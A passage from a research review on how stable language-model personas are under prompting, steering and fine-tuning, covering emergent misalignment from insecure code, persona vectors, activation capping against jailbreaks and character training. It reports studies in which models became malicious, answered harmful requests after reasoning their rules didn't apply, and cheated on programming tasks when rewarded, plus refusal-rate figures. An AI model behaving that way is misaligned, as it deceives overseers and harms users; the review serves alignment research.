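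Four models answered a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and repeated every question ten times. Consistency here is one divided by the typical spread of repeated answers, so the losses of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after secure code mean that the spread grew to roughly 4 times and 2.5 times its original size. After secure code, most of the answers that varied did so by one point on the six-point scale, whereas after insecure code they more often varied by two or more.

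The insecure models also chose extreme answers more often. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. This made the characters' average answers differ more from one another, which seems to conflict with a theory that characters become less distinct. Costa and Vicente interpret the extreme answers as a loss of nuance, with each character reduced to all-or-nothing opinions. A loss of general ability doesn't explain the change, because none of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test.

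To distinguish reweighting from collapse, researchers need a measurement that a change of character wouldn't affect. One candidate is the variety among characters' internal representations, which stays the same if fine-tuning shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction. Costa and Vicente measured how many directions this variety effectively occupied in Qwen3-235B. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the number by 10.5% in the final layer, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. This is some evidence for collapse, but it comes from one model with one training run per condition, and reweighting could also change the number if it doesn't shift every representation equally.

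Costa and Vicente suggest a more direct test, in which researchers train a model on harmful data while a second objective preserves its original answers in each assigned character. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, that would show that reweighting can happen without collapse. Researchers could also retrain a misaligned model on good data and check whether its characters recovered along with its default behaviour. If only the default behaviour recovered, that would suggest damage beyond a change in the Assistant.

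### Easy to install and easy to displace

If many behaviours share a few directions, a developer can improve all of them with examples from one subject, and someone with a small harmful dataset can spoil them the same way. Wang and colleagues showed both with GPT-4o. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made the model misaligned. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score almost to zero. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

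The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The invented model behaves the same way. If training on subject 1 has raised $s_1$ to 1, retraining on subject 2 until $s_2$ returns to zero lowers $s_1$ only to 0.36, because $d_1$ hasn't changed. So a persona can look fully restored while part of the narrow habit that displaced it remains.

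Recovery may not always be so quick. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. The apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

It is also unclear whether better initial alignment protects a model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), even after accounting for size. However, these models had more alignment to lose and may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' supervised experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, but in their reinforcement-learning experiments, the safety-trained model was more resistant.

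If a model's persona consisted of separate habits in each subject, a narrow fine-tune would do less damage outside its own subject. But developers would have to teach honesty separately in medicine, law and cookery, and a correction in one subject would not carry over to the others. Good and bad changes to the persona can use the same directions, so blocking the bad ones can also block the good ones. Learning a harmless task need not change the persona much. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, 26.9% of answers were misaligned after training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects, compared with 1.0% after training on an equal amount of harmless data from four subjects.

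## Does a persona that resists prompts and steering also resist training?

A model can keep its persona through a manipulative conversation, which leaves its weights unchanged, and still lose it after a short fine-tune. Personas that resist prompts and steering could also tend to resist training, but current experiments provide little evidence that they do.

### Finding and using a persona vector

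Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. (This is a different Chen from the one whose group measured basins.) To find the vector for flattery, a researcher writes two opposing system prompts, one telling the model to flatter the user and one telling it to be candid. The model answers the same neutral questions under both. The researcher then averages the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtracts:

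$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{h}_{\text{candid}}$$

The questions are the same in both sets, so their subject matter largely cancels out and the difference in manner remains. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations $h$ as the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v$$

A positive $c$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

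The same vectors track how training changes a persona. Runjin Chen's group fine-tuned models on datasets that induced bad traits, such as a set of wrong answers to maths problems, and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. This movement correlated strongly with the change in the trait. The group could also predict the change before training by measuring how far a dataset's answers differed from the model's own along the vector. Training on the real conversations that scored highest for a trait produced more of that trait than training on random ones, even after another model had filtered out the conversations that openly displayed it.

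Steering and training therefore seem to move a persona along roughly the same directions. These correlations are across datasets, though, so a developer can use them to judge which dataset will change a given model most, but not which of two models will change more on the same data.

### Steering during training

Persona vectors can also limit how much a fine-tune changes the persona. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during training and stop adding it afterwards. To see why this can work, suppose a harmful dataset fits best when the activation along the "evil" direction is 3, and the activation starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 3. If the researcher supplies the 3, the model fits the data without that weight change, and the activation returns to 0 when the steering stops.

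Runjin Chen's group found that this kept unwanted traits low, with little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Subtracting the vector from a finished model also suppressed the traits but lowered the MMLU score.

MMLU doesn't show whether the model still learned what the fine-tune was meant to teach. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning the facts also made the model hallucinate more. They then steered just strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level.

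| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Trained without steering | 93% |
| Trained with preventative steering | 79% |
| Trained normally, then steered while answering | 37% |

The steering that prevented the unwanted change also reduced learning by 14 percentage points. The model can't easily distinguish unfamiliar true facts from invented ones, so this task may require some of the tendency to guess that the steering suppresses. Steering might reduce learning less on a task that has less in common with the unwanted trait.

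Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) got weaker protection in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that induced flattery or hallucination, which raised the trait to 89% to 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, flattery still reached 28% to 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination stayed at 70% or more. They steered one layer per model, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

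The steering also changed behaviour it did not target. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 72% to 4%, a much larger change than in hallucination itself. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage. Steering against flattery raised the attack success rate on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes could be noise. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs and did not reveal the larger changes in behaviour.

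The effect of steering during training depends on its sign. Suppose the researcher in the invented example subtracts 2 during training instead of adding 3. The weights then have to produce 5 to fit the data, and the model stays at 5 when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, saw this kind of overshoot when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering away from the misaligned persona during training raised the rate to 50%, with a rise in all three repetitions. Steering in random directions left the rate at or below the unsteered level.

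But removing the same kind of direction from a finished 32-billion-parameter model cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. So an intervention that suppresses a persona in a finished model can strengthen that persona when researchers apply something similar during training.

By contrast, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing a set of persona directions throughout training. The results probably differ because removal deletes whatever the model builds along those directions, so the model can't compensate by building more, as it can with a fixed subtraction. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments also differed in model size and in how they updated the weights.

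### Holding a model near the Assistant

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character as a whole, while a persona vector tracks a single trait. To find the axis, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, using five system prompts per role and 240 questions. They used a judge model to remove answers in which the model didn't play the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. These vectors varied most along a direction with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and the default Assistant was near the consultants. The axis is the Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

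The researchers then had the models talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the current request than on any lasting change. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought a model back toward the Assistant.

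Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant in the first turn correlated moderately with harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52). But a model far from the Assistant isn't necessarily dangerous. The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, and the demons gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a floor on the model's position along the axis:

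$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is the floor. If the floor is 4, a model at 6 stays at 6 because the minimum is zero. For a model at 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 and raises the model to 4. Ordinary steering would push both models by the same amount.

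Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) that assign the model a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores for instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the floor from many combinations using these same measurements, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the models they studied, so a 60% cut would still let at least a quarter succeed.

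Capping acts while the model runs and leaves the weights as trainable as before, so someone who fine-tunes the model with the cap switched off faces no extra resistance. If the cap stayed on during training, the formula implies some protection. Whenever the model's position at a capped layer would fall below the floor, the cap sets it to $\tau$. Small changes to earlier layers then don't alter the capped position, and lowering the uncapped position further doesn't reduce the training loss. But training could still change the persona along other directions or in later layers. Lu and colleagues didn't fine-tune capped models, and they list steering during training as an open problem.

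### Characters built by training

Character training puts the persona into the weights, so it needs no intervention while the model runs. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

The process starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model uses the constitution to answer prompts in character, while the model in training answers them normally. Preference training then teaches the model in training to favour the in-character answers. In the last stage, that model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Fine-tuning on these adds details that the constitution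 left out.

Maiya and colleagues tested how well the personas resisted prompting by asking 500 ordinary questions and adding instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally. They trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had produced an answer. If a sarcastic model went back to sounding like a standard assistant, the classifier would tend to misidentify it.

Personas set only by a system prompt broke easily. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained characters held up best on average. Steering also made some answers exaggerated or incoherent. A judge model rated the trained characters' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model tested.

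In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual voice, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was 0.86 to 0.95 for the fully trained models and 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had skipped the last training stage, which used self-written material. That stage evidently helped the character withstand a contrary example, but the test did not include prompted or steered models.

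The personas weaken when the models work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. A 2026 experiment gave ten of the personas office tasks that ended with sending an email, and ran the emails through the same classifier. Its F1 score fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 on the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the persona survived. The classifier had learned from chat answers and may be worse at recognising personas in emails, and a model might sensibly drop its poetic manner in a work message. Still, good results in chat don't guarantee that a persona will hold elsewhere. Steering has a similar gap. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate it almost entirely on single chat turns, although many of the models now work as agents.

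### What each test pushes on

| Test | What pushes on the persona | Weights during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Capping under jailbreaks (Lu and colleagues) | Prompts that assign a harmful character | Fixed |
| Breaking character (Maiya and colleagues) | Instructions to stop role-playing | Fixed |
| Emails from agents | An unfamiliar kind of task | Fixed |
| Preventative steering (Tang and colleagues) | Data that induces an unwanted trait | Changing |

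Only preventative steering concerns resistance to training, and that resistance comes from the researcher's intervention, so the same persona would be unprotected in the next fine-tune unless someone steered again. Character training did change the weights, but Maiya and colleagues tested the characters only after that training had finished.

An invented example shows how a persona can resist prompts better than another but resist training less. Suppose each persona has a margin, meaning the size of push needed to dislodge it. Model A has a margin of 6 and model B has a margin of 3, so a prompt that pushes with a strength of 4 dislodges B's persona but not A's. Now suppose each harmful training example reduces A's margin by 0.5 but B's by only 0.1, because A's behaviour is more sensitive to changes in its weights. A loses its persona after 12 examples and B after 30.

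If both margins shrank at the same rate, A would last twice as long as B. Resistance to prompts should therefore predict resistance to training when models differ mainly in their margins, but not when they differ mainly in sensitivity. Sensitivity seems to vary a lot, since fine-tuning on the same 100 maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but barely affected Llama.

### Do the kinds of stability go together?

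Even two measures of stability under prompts can be unrelated. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire while playing different characters, a test Costa and Vicente later used on fine-tuned models. They measured how consistently each model repeated its answers within a character and how much its answers changed between characters. The correlation between the two measures was −0.03. With only 15 models, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

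Consistency within a character depended almost entirely on which company's model family was tested, and Claude models were by far the most consistent. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training determines this consistency. If so, further training should be able to undo it. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, even training on harmless code removed much of the consistency, which suggests that it can.

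In the same experiments, a model's ordinary behaviour revealed little about its response to training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o started with almost identical alignment scores, 93.3 and 93.2 out of 100. After fine-tuning on the same insecure code with the same nominal settings, GPT-4.1 fell to 41.9 and GPT-4o to 67.7. The study measured consistency under prompts and damage from training in the same models, which is close to the comparison needed. But it covered only four model families, on two training platforms with different settings, so it can't show whether more consistent models resist training better.

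Resistance to steering also may not predict resistance to training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) mapped which traits persona vectors could shift. Some traits seemed impossible to steer because the usual method couldn't find a direction for them. A vector from a related fine-tuned model did shift such a trait, so the apparent resistance came partly from the method. The paper leaves open whether its map of steerable traits would still hold after fine-tuning.

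Steering also works best at different layers from those where fine-tuning most readily spreads behaviour to other subjects. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards unsafe advice, the effect was strongest in the middle layers and often small in the early and late ones. In their fine-tuning experiments, unsafe behaviour generally spread less readily to other subjects when the trained layers were deeper. The steering measurements were noisy, but they showed no similar trend. A developer who protected only the most steerable layers could therefore leave unprotected the ones where training spreads unsafe behaviour most.

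Behaviour produced by building steering into a model's weights can still be lost in fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* describes edits that make a model behave permanently as if someone were steering it. After routine fine-tuning, the edits were still present in the weights, but in some runs the behaviour had reverted. The study covered two behaviours in five models and didn't compare the edits with behaviour learned through training.

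In separate tests, Minder and colleagues changed each model's chat format and deleted a direction linked to refusal from its weights. This compares a prompt change with a weight change, but a single deletion is much simpler than training, which can keep adjusting the weights until the behaviour changes.

None of these studies measures how well a wide range of models resist prompts or steering and then fine-tunes them all in the same way. The Open Character Training models would suit such a test because they combine 11 personas with three base models, and Maiya and colleagues have already measured how well they resist prompts. Researchers have since fine-tuned some of these models further. A full comparison would also need several learning rates and both harmful and corrective data.

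## Does character training make a persona harder to change?

In 2026, three groups trained language models to have a firmer character and then trained them to misbehave. In two of the studies, models with the extra character training usually showed less damage on subjects the harmful data didn't cover. In the third, the extra training delayed a harmful behaviour that later training rewarded directly, but the behaviour ended up about as common as it would have been anyway. None of the groups fully separated the effect of the character from the effect of more training in general.

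### Rewarding good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, from medicine to games. One tested whether the model would correct an unsupported medical claim, and another whether it would introduce a risky firmware update in stages. These conversations made up 5% of the training mixture, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning data. The team also trained a comparison model on the ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing.

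The trait-trained model scored 0.607 on new conversations about seven of the traits, while the comparison model scored 0.406. It also did better on 44 of 53 tests that other teams had designed for other purposes. In a separate run where all the added conversations were about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Good behaviour can evidently spread from one subject to others, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment.

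The researchers first tested whether the behaviour would persist under pressure by adding an instruction to the start of each conversation. They averaged the scores on five health and mental health tests.

| Added instruction | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give forbidden mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
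| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The instruction to give poor medical guidance lowered the comparison model's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The instruction to be careful raised their scores by nearly the same amount, 0.088 and 0.093 respectively. The trait-trained model was selectively stable against prompts, because the harmful instruction affected it less than the comparison model while the helpful one affected both about equally.

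The trait-trained model behaved better partly because it refused more often. It refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the questions both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

They then fine-tuned the model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, this time comparing it with a version from before the reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell.

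| Test | Fall in the earlier model | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (answers to health questions) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at health, which was the purpose of the fine-tune, but they differed far more on the other three tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report spillover ratios, but their figures are enough to calculate them. The average fall on the two health tests was 0.325 for the earlier model and 0.26 for the trait-trained one, and the average fall on the other three was 0.363 and 0.103. The ratios are therefore

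$$\frac{0.363}{0.325} \approx 1.12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.103}{0.26} \approx 0.40 .$$

A fall of 0.1 may represent different amounts of damage on different tests, so the 1.12 doesn't establish that damage was greater outside health than inside it. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both took the same five tests.

A lower spillover ratio could also result from less damage on the target, since the ratio tends to grow as the targeted behaviour strengthens. The trait-trained model's health scores fell 80% as far as the earlier model's. Damage elsewhere would have been 0.29 if it had shrunk in proportion to the health damage, or 0.23 if it had shrunk with the square of the health damage. It was actually 0.10, so the smaller health damage probably explains only part of the difference.

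The choice of comparison model is a bigger problem. The earlier model had received none of the reinforcement learning, and 95% of that training had nothing to do with the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench good behaviour, and they call the result preliminary. The comparison on prompts doesn't have this problem because both of its models had received the same amount of training.

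The researchers had already trained a model that would have made a better control. It saw the same conversations as the trait-trained model but was rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model was not significantly better than the comparison model on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model was better on seven. Rewarding the traits therefore explains the trait-trained model's better default behaviour. Fine-tuning the helpfulness-trained model on the bad medical advice would have shown whether that reward also explains the trait-trained model's resistance to such fine-tuning.

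### Eleven personas and the same harmful data

A post from March 2026, *Context Awareness*, describes a test of the 11 personas from Open Character Training. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen 2.5 7B version of each persona, along with the original Qwen model, on four harmful datasets: insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. They trained a separate model for each combination of persona and dataset. (An overview in the post mentions only insecure code as training data, but the detailed specifications and the results describe all four.)

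Each persona was a LoRA adapter, which the researchers froze before training a second adapter on the harmful data. The original model's weights were frozen too, so freezing didn't give the personas an unfair advantage. Full fine-tuning, which can overwrite the earlier weights, might still remove a persona more easily.

The researchers asked each model eight general questions, 50 times each, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and scores of 30 or below counted as severely misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure code had almost no effect on the answers, so the researchers left it out of the main results, leaving 1,200 answers per persona.

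The original Qwen model gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time, and all 11 personas had lower rates. The humorous persona had the lowest, at 4.4%. The rate was 4.8% for the flattering persona and 5.3% for the sarcastic one, although neither trait has any obvious connection to safety. Even a persona trained to take "a quiet pleasure in causing harm" had a rate of 6.0%, but its constitution included an instruction to hide its malice, so the judge may have missed some of its worst answers.

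These differences are less certain than the unanimous result suggests. The rates correspond to 84 severe answers from the original model, about 53 from the humorous persona and 72 from the malicious one. The gap between 84 and 72 could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 84 and 53, but all 11 comparisons rely on the same original model, with one training run per dataset. If those runs happened to go badly, every persona would look protective. The same problem affects the average alignment scores, which were between 84.6 and 85.8 for the 11 personas and 80.0 for the original model. A few more runs of the original model would show whether the gap is real.

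The protection also depended on the training data. After training on bad medical advice, the severe rate was 13.0% for the original model and 8.8% for the humorous persona. After training on risky financial advice, the mathematical persona did slightly worse than the original model, at 5.2% compared with 4.5%. The same persona did better than the original model after training on the sports data, at 0.8% compared with 3.5%.

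On Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of persona mattered much more. The personas trained for goodness and for love each gave 1,200 answers, and none scored 50 or below. The sarcastic persona gave severely misaligned answers 17.2% of the time, and its average alignment score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for the original Llama.

Sarcasm may have made Llama vulnerable because a sarcastic character might plausibly give blatantly bad advice, which is consistent with the sarcasm-related features that Wang and colleagues found. If the harmful data fits a persona the model already has, training can strengthen that persona rather than displace it. This doesn't explain why the sarcastic Qwen model was fine. Part of the Llama figure may also reflect a contemptuous manner the model had before the harmful training.

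In the Qwen models, the researchers also found the direction in which the original model's activations moved during harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far the goodness persona moved along it. The persona moved more slowly than the original model and levelled off at a lower value. However, they defined the direction by the original model's movement, so a persona that changed just as much in a different direction would also have appeared to resist.

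The eight questions were also deliberately unrelated to the training data, so they measure how much misalignment reached other subjects but not how well each model learned the bad advice. Without both measurements, we can't calculate a spillover ratio, and the personas may have learned less from the harmful data overall. Li, Dai and colleagues found that misaligned models answer more maliciously when a prompt is closer to their training data, so the questions may also miss some of the damage.

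### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Bad medical advice affects a persona indirectly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when training directly rewards behaviour that the persona forbids. They gave copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a constitution with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses to six others, and favour America. The original model rarely showed the last two preferences, so they were a clear sign of whether the training had worked.

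The constitution had three versions. One gave no reasons for the rules, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. The researchers trained a model on each version, first using documents about the character, then example answers, then reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies.

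The next round of reinforcement learning rewarded full answers to harmful requests in one context and penalised them in ordinary conversation. In the rewarded context, the share of new requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose as follows.

| | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |

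The character slowed the change without preventing it, so a test that stopped halfway would have overstated the resistance.

Even the slowing may not mean the character-trained models responded less to each training step, because they started from a lower rate of harmful answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of gpt-oss-20b answering a request harmfully rose from about 0.09 to 4.6, a factor of roughly 50. The odds for the character-trained models rose from at most 0.014 to 1.5, a factor of more than 100. Measured by odds, they changed at least as fast as the original model. In percentage points, they changed less, by about 59 compared with 74. Neither scale is the correct one, but odds fit the persona selection model better.

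A low starting rate can also slow reinforcement learning because training can only reinforce answers the model produces. For each request, the model wrote 16 answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If each answer had an 8.1% chance of being seriously harmful, 74% of groups would contain at least one such answer, compared with 20% if the chance were 1.4%. These figures are illustrative, since the real chance varies between requests and a partly helpful answer can also earn some reward.

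Leaving out the rule against harm made little difference. Khursheed and colleagues removed it from the constitution that gave no reasons and repeated the whole procedure. The new model's rate of harmful answers still started at 0.7% or less and reached 58.7% after 60 steps, compared with 55.0% to 64.3% for the models with the rule. That rule therefore doesn't explain why the change was slower. But the new model was also trained on four other rules, including honesty, so the result doesn't show what the same amount of training would do without a character.

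The researchers also tried to protect the character by continuing to reward it during the harmful training, using the constitution's judge to score answers to all the other requests. Six character-trained runs reached 16% to 32% after 60 steps and 57% to 73% after 120. With the same reward, the original gpt-oss-20b had already reached 67% after 60 steps. Continued reward therefore seems to help more when the model already has the character, but it didn't stop the change.

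### What changed and what survived

By the end, the character-trained models gave harmful answers about as often as the original model, but their reasoning differed. In 92% of cases, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a crime was non-violent. The original model did this in 34% of cases and often gave no justification. The character-trained models had apparently kept some knowledge of their rules and learned to interpret them narrowly. Putting the constitution back into the prompt reduced the harmful answers somewhat, but most of the effect of training remained. A test that only asked such a model to describe its values could easily miss the change.

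Other parts of the character survived to different degrees. On a test of honesty under pressure, lying increased in gpt-oss-20b but barely changed in the character-trained models. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded even though the training didn't oppose it. Basing the other rules on loyalty to America did not consistently make the character more durable. If a persona were a single setting in the model, its parts should have weakened together, so these results suggest that some traits can be more stable than others.

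Khursheed and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The model with assigned rules reached 52%, and the one whose rules came from loyalty to America reached 13%. Repeated runs varied so much that the researchers don't treat those two models as different. On written tasks that didn't resemble the training, both cheated about half as often as the original. They had also cheated less on these tasks before the reward changed, so they kept an existing advantage.

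Together with the OpenAI results, this suggests that character training better protects behaviour that later training doesn't target than behaviour that it does. The evidence is still limited. Khursheed and colleagues tested one model at one size, with only one training run per constitution, and their pro-America, cheese-loving character is not typical of a commercial assistant.

### Inertia, hardening or discrimination?

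Character training could protect a persona in at least three ways. The simplest is inertia, where extra training of any kind makes a model slower to change afterwards. Another is a hardened persona, where training makes this particular character harder to displace. *Context Awareness* favours a third explanation, that a model which has applied its character in many situations gets better at distinguishing between kinds of message. It could then learn from bad medical advice without treating the advice as evidence about its whole character.

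Each explanation makes different predictions, at least in its simplest form.

| | Inertia | Hardened persona | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would equal training without a character protect as well? | Yes | No | Only if it taught the same skill |
| How fast would the model learn a harmless new task? | More slowly | At the usual speed | At the usual speed |
| How fast would it learn the harmful task itself? | More slowly | Somewhat more slowly | At about the usual speed |
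| How much would spillover change, for equal learning of the harmful task? | Not at all | It would fall | It would fall |

The inertia explanation fits the Qwen results well. The 11 personas, which included humour, mathematics and flattery, had little in common except the training procedure, yet they ended up with nearly the same alignment score. It also fits the finding that removing the rule against harm made no difference. But the sarcastic Llama model went through the same procedure as the loving one and became far more vulnerable, so the content of the character must matter in at least some models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues also found that longer pretraining made models more sensitive to later fine-tuning, so extra training doesn't always make a model resistant to change.

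The spillover ratios are also difficult to explain by inertia alone. In the invented model of emergent misalignment, $s_i = a\,p + b\,d_i$, suppose a hardened persona lets the shared variable $p$ change at only a fraction $k$ of its usual speed, while the subject's own $d_i$ changes normally. After training on one subject, the spillover ratio is

$$\frac{k\,a^2}{k\,a^2 + b^2} .$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the ratio falls from 0.80 for an ordinary persona ($k = 1$) to 0.29 if $k$ is 0.1. Inertia would slow $p$ and $d_i$ equally, so the model would take longer to reach the same point, but the ratio would stay at 0.80. In the OpenAI experiment, the trait-trained model showed 20% less damage on health and 72% less elsewhere, which looks more like a persona that is harder to move than like inertia.

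That pattern doesn't show what made the persona harder to change. Ordinary reinforcement learning might also have this effect, since it rewards a model for acting as a competent assistant over many thousands of tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of supervised fine-tuning may bring out a persona only shallowly, while some kinds of reinforcement learning entrench it. If they are right, the method and amount of training could matter as much as the character itself.

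The harmful-answer experiment gives less support to the idea that character training hardens a persona. The odds of a harmful answer rose at least as fast in the character-trained models as in the original, so their main advantage may have been a lower starting rate. A hardened persona should also have made them less sensitive to the training. But this training rewarded the harmful behaviour directly, so the models could have learned it as an exception without changing the persona.

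The evidence for better discrimination is the weakest. *Context Awareness* tested the idea with four new constitutions, one of which consisted only of statements about handling different kinds of message, such as treating corrupted data as "a warning label, not a new worldview". Training on this skill alone did not make the model more resistant. Its severe misalignment rate was 7.9%, slightly above the original model's 7.0%, and about 16% after training on bad medical advice, compared with 13.0%.

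A constitution that combined such statements with ordinary good traits had the lowest rate, 3.8%. But each of the new constitutions had only about 240 answers, so 3.8% is nine answers and 7.9% is nineteen. That is too few to show that the combined version did better than the humorous persona, which had a rate of 4.4%. The results don't rule out some benefit from discrimination, but they give no sign that it works by itself.

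The researchers also added a reflection after each harmful example, in which the original model assessed the bad advice it appeared to have given. This protected the model somewhat, though less than training it for goodness had. The reflections may have helped the model treat the bad advice as a special case. But they were also examples of sensible behaviour, and mixing such examples into harmful data could help even if the model got no better at making that distinction.

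In the study by Khursheed and colleagues, recognising a harmful request did not reliably stop the character-trained models from answering it, because training had rewarded answering. By the end of training, about 86% of their seriously harmful answers came after reasoning that contained a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it. The figure for the original gpt-oss-20b was 24%.

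### The missing controls

| Control | Jagadeesh and colleagues | *Context Awareness* | Khursheed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal earlier training without the target character | For prompts, but not for fine-tuning | No | No |
| Different characters given the same training | No | 11 personas and 4 new constitutions | 3 versions of the same rules, and 1 without the harm rule |
| Scores both on the trained behaviour and beyond it | Yes | Only beyond it | Yes |
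| Later training that corrects a fault | No | No | No |

The most important missing control is a model given the same amount of training without the target character. Khursheed and colleagues compared their model with the released gpt-oss-20b, which had no extra training, so their result can't separate the effect of the character from the effect of the three stages used to instil it. Their review of earlier work also describes the OpenAI fine-tuning comparison as matched for compute, but only the comparisons before fine-tuning were.

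Training a model on a nearly empty constitution with the Open Character Training procedure could fill the gap. The constitution's traits could be as bland as answering the user's question, with the same number of examples and variety of situations. A second control could use an equal amount of unrelated text and no constitution. If both controls protected a model as well as the goodness persona does, inertia would be the best explanation. If only the bland constitution did, the varied situations would probably be responsible. If neither did, the character itself would matter.

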